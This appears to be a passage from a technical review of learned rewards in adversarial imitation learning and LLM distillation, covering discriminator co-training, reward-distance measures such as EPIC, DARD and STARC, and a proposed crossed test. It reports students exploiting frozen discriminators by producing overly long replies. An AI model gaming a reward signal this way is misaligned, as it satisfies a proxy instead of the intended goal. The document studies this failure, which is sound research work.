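Even with one language model, the pairing changes during training, because the model's answers move away from those the discriminator learned to classify. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen discriminator with one that keeps learning. The method, generative adversarial distillation, trains a student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, from its replies alone. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student and learns to score the teacher's reply above the student's, as in Ma and colleagues' work on persistent negatives.

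For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's replies, then paused its training while the discriminator learned, over two epochs, to tell the student's replies from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was writing excessively long replies of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such failure over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning alongside the student.

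Replies still grew somewhat longer, though. On the main test set, those of the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after it, while the teacher's averaged 329. Chi and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable reply length, so their results would leave out the checkpoints with the most extreme lengths. GPT-4o scored the student slightly above its teacher, at 52.1 against 51.7, but it may be biased towards longer replies.

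Wiliński and colleagues traced a similar failure to the discriminator's weights, which they could inspect because their method, PARED, uses only eight named features. In the discriminators fitted to replies from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the weights on length were positive for both adult and child audiences. When they froze these discriminators and trained the model on them, its replies grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, compared with 532 for the expert's replies.

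By the end, the frozen reward's AUC had fallen to 0.076, so it scored the expert's reply above the model's in fewer than 8% of random pairs. When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminators during training, the replies stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54.

They also repeated the experiment without the length feature, and starting from a model they had not fine-tuned on the demonstrations. A judge model compared each trained model's replies with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, excluding ties.

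| Discriminator | Start without fine-tuning | Start after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| With length, frozen | 67.0 | 58.1 |
| With length, refitted | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| Without length, frozen | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Without length, refitted | 84.6 | 84.6 |

Refitting made a large difference in only one case, the fine-tuned model with the length feature. Removing the length feature worked almost as well as refitting for that model, and much better than refitting for the model without fine-tuning. So a frozen reward doesn't always fail, and refitting doesn't fully make up for a poorly chosen feature.

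Wiliński and colleagues fitted each initial discriminator to replies from its own starting model, so the two models had different frozen rewards as well as different weights. Training each model on both frozen rewards would show whether the fine-tuned model did worse because of its reward or because it found the shortcut more easily.

### Matching the discriminator to the student

A stronger discriminator does not necessarily improve training. Chi and colleagues normally used a discriminator the same size as the student. When they instead trained the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, its score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7-billion student, doubling the discriminator's size lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5, a difference that may be noise.

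Initial training of both models also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 without initial training for the discriminator, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 49.7 without its own initial fine-tuning, and Chi and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could then identify its replies too easily.

At the opposite extreme, the discriminator has too little information to tell the policy's answers from the expert's. In RARO, the method of *Escaping the Verifier*, a critic serves as the discriminator. If the critic sees one answer at a time, it can only guess once the policy matches the expert, and its guesses make the reward very noisy. RARO instead shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and allows it to output a tie.

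Its developers, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, report gains over methods without an answer checker: 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle, 8.2 on mathematics and 19.1 in the win rate of poems against the expert's. Because the policy and the critic share their weights, these are results for the pair and don't show how well the critic would train a separate model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODA* that continuous refitting is unnecessary. They collect the student's replies once, before any training, and pair each with the teacher's reply to the same prompt. After a short round of fine-tuning, they train the student with direct preference optimisation, which makes the teacher's replies more likely relative to the student's old ones and needs no separate discriminator. They report that this method matched or beat generative adversarial distillation in 15 of 16 combinations of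 student and test set, and trained ten times faster.

The frozen discriminators failed because the student could search for new replies with high scores. Direct preference optimisation trains only on the saved pairs, so the student never searches for high-scoring replies. SODA's success therefore doesn't show that a frozen discriminator would be safe to optimise against.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the rejected replies should come from the student itself, since an unrelated model may make mistakes that the student never would. Their argument fits the finding that rewards trained on Pythia's own answers had the highest variance for Pythia. It also suggests that the same training pairs may be less useful for another student.

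Wiliński and colleagues tried a similar approach as a baseline, treating the expert's replies as preferred and saved model replies as rejected. When training started from the fine-tuned Qwen model, the baseline won 82.0% of comparisons with the original model, against 85.8% for PARED, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Without fine-tuning first, it won only 46.9%, so even a method without a separate discriminator can depend heavily on the starting model.

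### What depends on the reward and what on the pairing

Once somebody freezes a reward, its scores for two given answers no longer depend on which model wrote them or which model will use the reward. Almost every measure of success also depends on something else:

| Result | What it depends on besides the reward |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against the true reward | Which pairs of answers are in the test |
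| Gain from selecting an answer | The quality and variety of the candidates |
| Speed of training | How likely the model is to give each answer, and the training algorithm |
| Whether long training exploits an error | Which new answers the model finds, and whether the discriminator adapts |

Selection is the easiest of these uses to transfer, because the reward only has to rank existing answers. The six rewards that improved Qwen2.5-7B's answers are good evidence of this kind of transfer. During training, the model's answers also change, so the variance of the reward and its accuracy on those answers can change too.

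If the discriminator keeps learning, no single reward produces the result. As with co-trained policies in control tasks, the student's success in generative adversarial distillation doesn't show that the final discriminator could train another student.

Which of two methods works better can also depend on the model. Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with training on the plain average of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B won 85.8% of comparisons with its original version under PARED and 73.8% under the plain average. With Gemma 3-4B and the same demonstrations, the order reversed, with 61.8% for PARED and 75.9% for the average. PARED fits its discriminators to each model's own replies, so the two models did not receive the same learned reward, and the reversal reflects the method and the model together. Part of it may also reflect the judge model's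 stylistic bias, since they used only one judge.

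## How to compare rewards learned with different generators

If a researcher learns two rewards from the same demonstrations, one with a small generator and one with a large one, each run produces reward values and a discriminator accuracy. Both depend on the generator as well as on the expert, so comparing them directly between runs can be misleading.

With an ideal discriminator, the log-odds reward for a behaviour is zero when the expert and the generator do it equally often, so the zero point changes with the generator from run to run. The expert's average reward equals the KL divergence between the expert and the generator, which measures how badly the generator imitates the expert. The same expert behaviour can therefore receive ten times as much learned reward in one run as in another.

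The table uses the earlier example with three actions and four generators. Its last column shows how far each learned reward is from the true one, on a scale from 0 (equal up to an added constant and a positive factor) to 1 (exactly opposite).

| Generator | Best accuracy | Expert's average learned reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 68% | 0.30 | 0 |
| B-heavy | 55% | 0.03 | 0.54 |
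| C-light | 55% | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Expert copy | 50% | 0 | Undefined |

To get the distance, we give the three actions equal weight, calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the learned and true rewards, and take √((1 − ρ)/2). The correlations for the first three generators are 1, 0.42 and −0.81. The reward learned with the expert copy is zero for every action, so its correlation is undefined.

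The B-heavy and C-light generators give the same accuracy, but the rewards learned with them are at very different distances from the true reward. Higher accuracy isn't a sign of a better reward either. Against a generator that picks A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, the best accuracy is 64%, but the learned reward is 0.96 from the true one.

These distances are for log-odds rewards. AIRL's function f would have a distance of 0 with all four generators, since it doesn't depend on the generator in a one-state world. Anyone who compares AIRL runs should state whether the comparison uses the log-odds, f, or g (the part of f meant to be the reward).

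### Removing shaping with EPIC

With more than one state, two rewards can have a low correlation and still lead to the same behaviour, because they may differ only by potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes shaping first. It converts each reward R to a canonical form:

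C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lower-case letters stand for one particular transition. The capitals stand for states and actions that we draw independently from distributions we choose.

Shaping does not change the canonical form. It adds γh(s′) − h(s) to R, which changes the form's four terms by γh(s′) − h(s), γ(γm − h(s′)), −(γm − h(s)) and −γ(γm − m), where m is the average of h. These changes add up to zero.

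EPIC converts two rewards to a canonical form that removes shaping, then computes the Pearson distance between them, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. Because correlation ignores added constants and positive factors, EPIC is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling.

EPIC can distinguish rewards that fit the same demonstrations equally well, such as the hallway's rewards for food and for going left. The EPIC distance between those two is 0.61 if we weight all states and actions equally and use only possible moves. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in a small grid. Two rewards with a distance of 0.27 have the same optimal policy if every step goes where the agent intends, but different optimal policies if the floor is slippery. Training new policies on the non-slippery floor would not reveal the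 difference.

They also prove a bound on the regret of the best policy for the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions made by the two rewards' optimal policies. For every transition, K times the coverage distribution must be at least as large as the distribution produced by either policy at any time. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

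The bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and the true reward has size 1 and values between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 200 anyway. Even in the best case, with K = 1, the bound is 1,600 times the distance, so it is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125. In a world with 100 states and four actions, K can be as high as 40,000 for a uniform coverage distribution. The theorem is useful mainly because it guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, even under new dynamics, provided the coverage is adequate.

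### Distances and new policies in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the success of new policies in the maze that Fu and colleagues used. They learned rewards from synthetic data by several methods, then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and with the wall moved. The table gives average true returns over nine training runs.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Co-trained policy | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
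|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's co-trained policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's rewards failed in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the generator made but not for those of a policy starting from scratch. Unlike the co-trained policies' returns, the distances predicted this failure.

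This result conflicts with that of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward did train successful policies after the wall moved. In the later experiment, AIRL trained more slowly and less stably than the other methods, which may partly explain the conflict. The rewards also fall into two clear groups, so the experiment doesn't show that EPIC can reliably rank rewards that are closer together.

### Which samples to compare on

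A distance between two rewards only measures how much they disagree on the transitions used to compute it. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions and 0.00005 on the expert's transitions. On both sets, it was closer to the true reward than every learned reward in the table. But new policies trained on it scored −30.4, as badly as those trained on AIRL's action-dependent reward.

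A mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the problem, giving a distance of 0.40. The expert's actions often took the agent around the wall, and the random actions then took it off the direct path, so the mixture reached the spot more often than either policy alone.

The weights matter even in the three-action example. If we weight the actions by how often the expert takes them, the B-heavy reward's distance falls from 0.54 to 0.37. If we leave C out of the comparison, the distance falls to 0, because the reward correctly ranks A above B and its error involves C.

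### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages over all pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. A discriminator trained on driving never receives a sample in which the car jumps from the slip road to the next town, so its output for such a jump is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) found in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that these arbitrary values can make EPIC useless for comparing learned rewards.

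Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still contain impossible moves from S′ to S″, but the two states are usually close together.

In a task where an agent must avoid bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues trained a reward network on a shaped version of the true reward. Policies trained on the network's reward scored 12.0, while those trained on the unshaped true reward scored 9.6. The learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD.

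In a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. Its distances were 0.18 for the reward whose policies scored 82.3 and 0.17 for the one whose policies scored 32.8. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, although this small gap barely reflects how much worse the second reward was.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same when someone uses the reward, so it is less suitable for testing transfer to a changed environment. It also does badly when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves only slightly at each step. Small errors in the reward network can then outweigh the real differences in reward.

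Another problem arises when we have rewards for only some transitions and cannot query the reward function for the others. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time makes fewer than 400 different transitions. EPIC's usual estimate still divides by the number of transitions it would have with complete data, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

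They demonstrated this by adding random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times and calculating the canonical reward of one transition each time. The standard deviation of these canonical rewards should be zero, and with complete data it was. It rose to 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds four more averages to the canonical form to cancel more of the leftover shaping. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive an upper limit on SRRD's leftover shaping, relative to the size of the rewards, that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. In 20-by-20 worlds, they compared samples of a reward with samples of a shaped version of it. The distance should be 0, and SRRD came closest when data were scarce. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did little better than a comparison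 that left the shaping in. They made the shaping up to five times as large as the reward, which favours a method designed to remove it.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from, using a classifier that matches each reward to the most similar labelled rewards. Across 28 combinations of seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. This is evidence that the distances capture something consistent about each agent. It doesn't show that the rewards describe the agents' goals, because the classifier would also be able to distinguish agents using rewards that describe only their habits.

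Missing records are a smaller problem when the reward network is frozen, because we can compute its reward for any transition, but we still have to decide which of those rewards to trust.

### Small distances with large regret

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be small even when using the wrong one loses a large share of the achievable return. This can happen because EPIC's regret bound scales with the size of the reward values, which may be large even if the agent's choices make little difference to its return.

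Suppose sunshine and rain are equally likely at every step. A driver gets a reward of 10 in sunshine and 0 in rain, plus 1 for leaving a wide gap. A second reward has the same weather term but gives 1 for a narrow gap instead. With a discount of 0.99, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.10, because most of the variation comes from the weather. But an optimal policy for the second reward always leaves a narrow gap, which is the worst choice under the first. If sunshine gives a reward of 100 instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.01, but the policy is just as bad. DARD gives the same distances in this example.

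STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoid this problem. Besides removing shaping, they replace each reward by its average over the next states that the action can lead to. One version picks a fixed policy, such as random behaviour, calculates each state's value V under it, and uses

C(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The weather term then disappears, because the driver cannot affect it. After rescaling, the two driving rewards are exact opposites, so the distance between them is the largest possible.

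Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the chosen environment. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

These guarantees apply to one environment at a time. The rewards for food and for going left have a STARC distance of 0 in the original hallway, but the maximum distance after somebody swaps the rooms. Someone who plans to reuse a reward in a new environment should calculate STARC with that environment's dynamics, or use EPIC if those dynamics are unknown.

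In small random environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimating STARC from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites, whose true distance is 2. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order, but their sizes were misleading. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating values can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct distances were supposed to avoid.

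### A crossed test

Distances don't show how a particular learner will respond to a reward. A crossed test does this by pairing every reward with every kind of learner. Some earlier experiments contain parts of such a test. McKinney and colleagues varied the generator's budget but gave their relearners the generator's own algorithm and settings. The R-AIRL transfer test applied six rewards to three datasets, but always to one model's answers. A full test could go as follows:

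1. Fix the demonstrations, the discriminator's design and training settings, and the formula that converts its output into a reward. Set some demonstrations aside.
2. Choose several generator configurations, ideally differing in one respect such as the training budget or the starting model. Learn several rewards with each, using different random seeds.
3. Freeze each reward at a point chosen in advance.
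4. Pool samples from the held-out demonstrations, from a random policy, and from every generator early, midway and late in training. Score all the rewards on this one set and calculate the distances between them. Include the true reward if it is known.
5. Train new learners of every configuration on every frozen reward, with several seeds, and measure their true return. If nobody knows the true reward, use a measure of success that played no part in reward learning.
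6. Repeat step 5 under changed dynamics.
7. Run the same learners on baseline rewards, and train policies by imitation alone.

The repeated seeds in step 2 show how much two rewards differ when the configuration stays the same. If rewards from different generators are 0.3 apart, and rewards from two runs with the same generator are also 0.3 apart, the distances give no evidence that changing the generator mattered.

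It matters when each reward is frozen, because a discriminator can become less informative as training continues. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) measured the correlation between learned and true rewards while three agents learned to reach three landmarks. The correlation stayed high with the paper's version of AIRL, but with a multi-agent version of GAIL it started high and then fell sharply. GAIL's final policies were still good, with a return of −52.8, compared with −43.2 for the expert and −391.3 for random behaviour. If one reward is frozen early and another late, a difference between them could therefore come from the timing rather than the generators.

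Yu and colleagues correlated the returns of whole trajectories. This method is simple, but Gleave and colleagues show that reward shaping can give such a correlation almost any value if episodes start in different states. The distances in step 4 are therefore safer.

After step 5, we should add the new learners' samples to the pool and recalculate the distances. A learner trained on Mirage would go to the overvalued spot, which the original samples might have missed.

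For language models that write one reply per prompt, we can subtract each prompt's average reward from the rewards of its replies, then calculate the Pearson distance between the resulting rewards. This removes differences in average reward between prompts, which don't affect the choice among replies to the same prompt or training with GRPO. The new learners in this setting are different pretrained models.

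The baselines help to explain success:

| Baseline | What to conclude if it does as well as the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Constant reward of +1 or −1 per step | The reward's sign and the length of episodes may explain the success |
| Output of an untrained reward network | The learner may succeed without useful guidance, for example because it could already do the task |
| Imitation alone, such as behavioural cloning | The learned reward offers no advantage over copying in this environment |

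Training each learner on the true reward, where possible, shows what it could achieve. A low score on a learned reward is uninformative if the same learner also fails on the true one.

### Two possible results

The next two tables contain invented numbers. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 100 is what the same learner achieves with the true reward. Suppose, for all three learners, the constant reward scores 20, the untrained network scores 5 and imitation alone scores 70.

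In the first invented result, rewards succeed only with learners of the configuration that produced them:

| Reward learned with | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 92 | 31 | 18 |
| Generator 2 | 27 | 88 | 35 |
| Generator 3 | 22 | 30 | 90 |

In the second invented result, every reward succeeds with every learner:

| Reward learned with | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
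|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 91 | 86 | 88 |
| Generator 2 | 87 | 90 | 85 |
| Generator 3 | 84 | 88 | 91 |

Someone who trained only learners with the same configuration as the generator could not tell the two cases apart, because both would give scores of about 90.

In the first result, each reward works only for one kind of learner. Perhaps each generator produced samples of the mistakes its own kind of learner makes early on, but not of the mistakes other kinds make. The rewards may also contain flaws that only other kinds of learner find. Inspecting the samples for which failed learners got high rewards could help distinguish these explanations.

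The second result is much better evidence that the learned rewards work. They beat all three baselines, and their success doesn't depend on a match between generator and learner, at least in these nine pairings. The result still doesn't show that the learned rewards match the true reward, since all nine pairings could also succeed with the hallway's reward for going left.

If one row is low and the others are high, that generator configuration probably produces poor rewards. If one column is low, that learner has trouble with all the learned rewards even though it can learn from the true one. For a language model, low reward variance might be the cause.

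Different parts of the test support different claims:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| High scores only where generator and learner share a configuration | The reward works for that kind of learner in this environment |
| High scores throughout, above the baselines | The reward works for all the tested learners in this environment |
| High scores throughout under changed dynamics | The reward also works after this particular change |
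| High probability of held-out demonstrations | The reward explains the data, given the behaviour model |
| Small distance from a known true reward on varied samples | The reward matches the true one on those samples |
| Small distance between rewards from different generators | The reward depends little on the generator |

The crossed test doesn't measure how well each reward fits the held-out demonstrations unless we add that measurement, which requires the action probabilities each reward predicts for them. If we assume the expert is noisily optimal, we can approximate these probabilities by training new learners on each reward with an entropy bonus.

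### When nobody knows the true reward

With real demonstrations, we usually can't calculate how far a learned reward is from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distances from one another. They expect the rewards in larger groups to be more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at similar results. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but changing only the generator leaves many possible sources of error unchanged.

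For example, suppose we add a fifth generator that picks A, B and C 85%, 14% and 1% of the time. The reward learned with it is only 0.07 from the C-light reward, but the two are 0.97 and 0.95 from the true reward. Both generators pick C too rarely, so both rewards overvalue it.

Rewards learned with very different generators can also share a mistake if the demonstrations or the discriminator's inputs are flawed. If every expert reply in the data is long, all the discriminators may reward length. Making the reward depend only on states can likewise lead every run to the same wrong goal. Comparing rewards from different experts, discriminator designs or environments can expose some of these errors, but not a mistake common to every run.

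Building a proxy for the true reward from a large set of human judgements may help. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward. Using this bound still requires an estimate of the proxy's distance from the true reward.

### Costs and partial tests

A crossed test quickly requires many runs. Learning five rewards with each of three generator configurations takes 15 runs. Training three kinds of learner on each reward with three seeds takes another 135, or 270 if we also test changed dynamics. The constant, untrained and true rewards add 54 runs, and imitation alone adds nine, so the total with changed dynamics is 348. The 135 runs aren't independent tests, because nine of them share each reward.

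Once the rewards exist, computing distances between them takes far less time than training new learners. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues calculated a rough version of EPIC for a set of rewards in 17 seconds. Someone who can't train new learners should at least score all the frozen rewards on one pooled set of samples. They should report the distances within and between configurations and where the samples came from. These results can show whether the reward depends on the generator, but not whether a new learner could use it.

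With a slightly larger budget, a researcher could learn three rewards with each of two configurations and train two new learners on each reward, one of each configuration. That takes 18 runs, plus four to train both learners on the true reward and on a constant one. Testing one unfamiliar learner is better than using the same budget for more seeds of the generator's own configuration, because the pattern in the first invented table can show up only with an unfamiliar learner.

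The report should put the co-trained policy's return and the new learners' returns in separate columns, whatever the budget. It should also list every generator configuration in full, show when each reward was frozen, and mark untested pairings as untested instead of averaging over the ones that were run.
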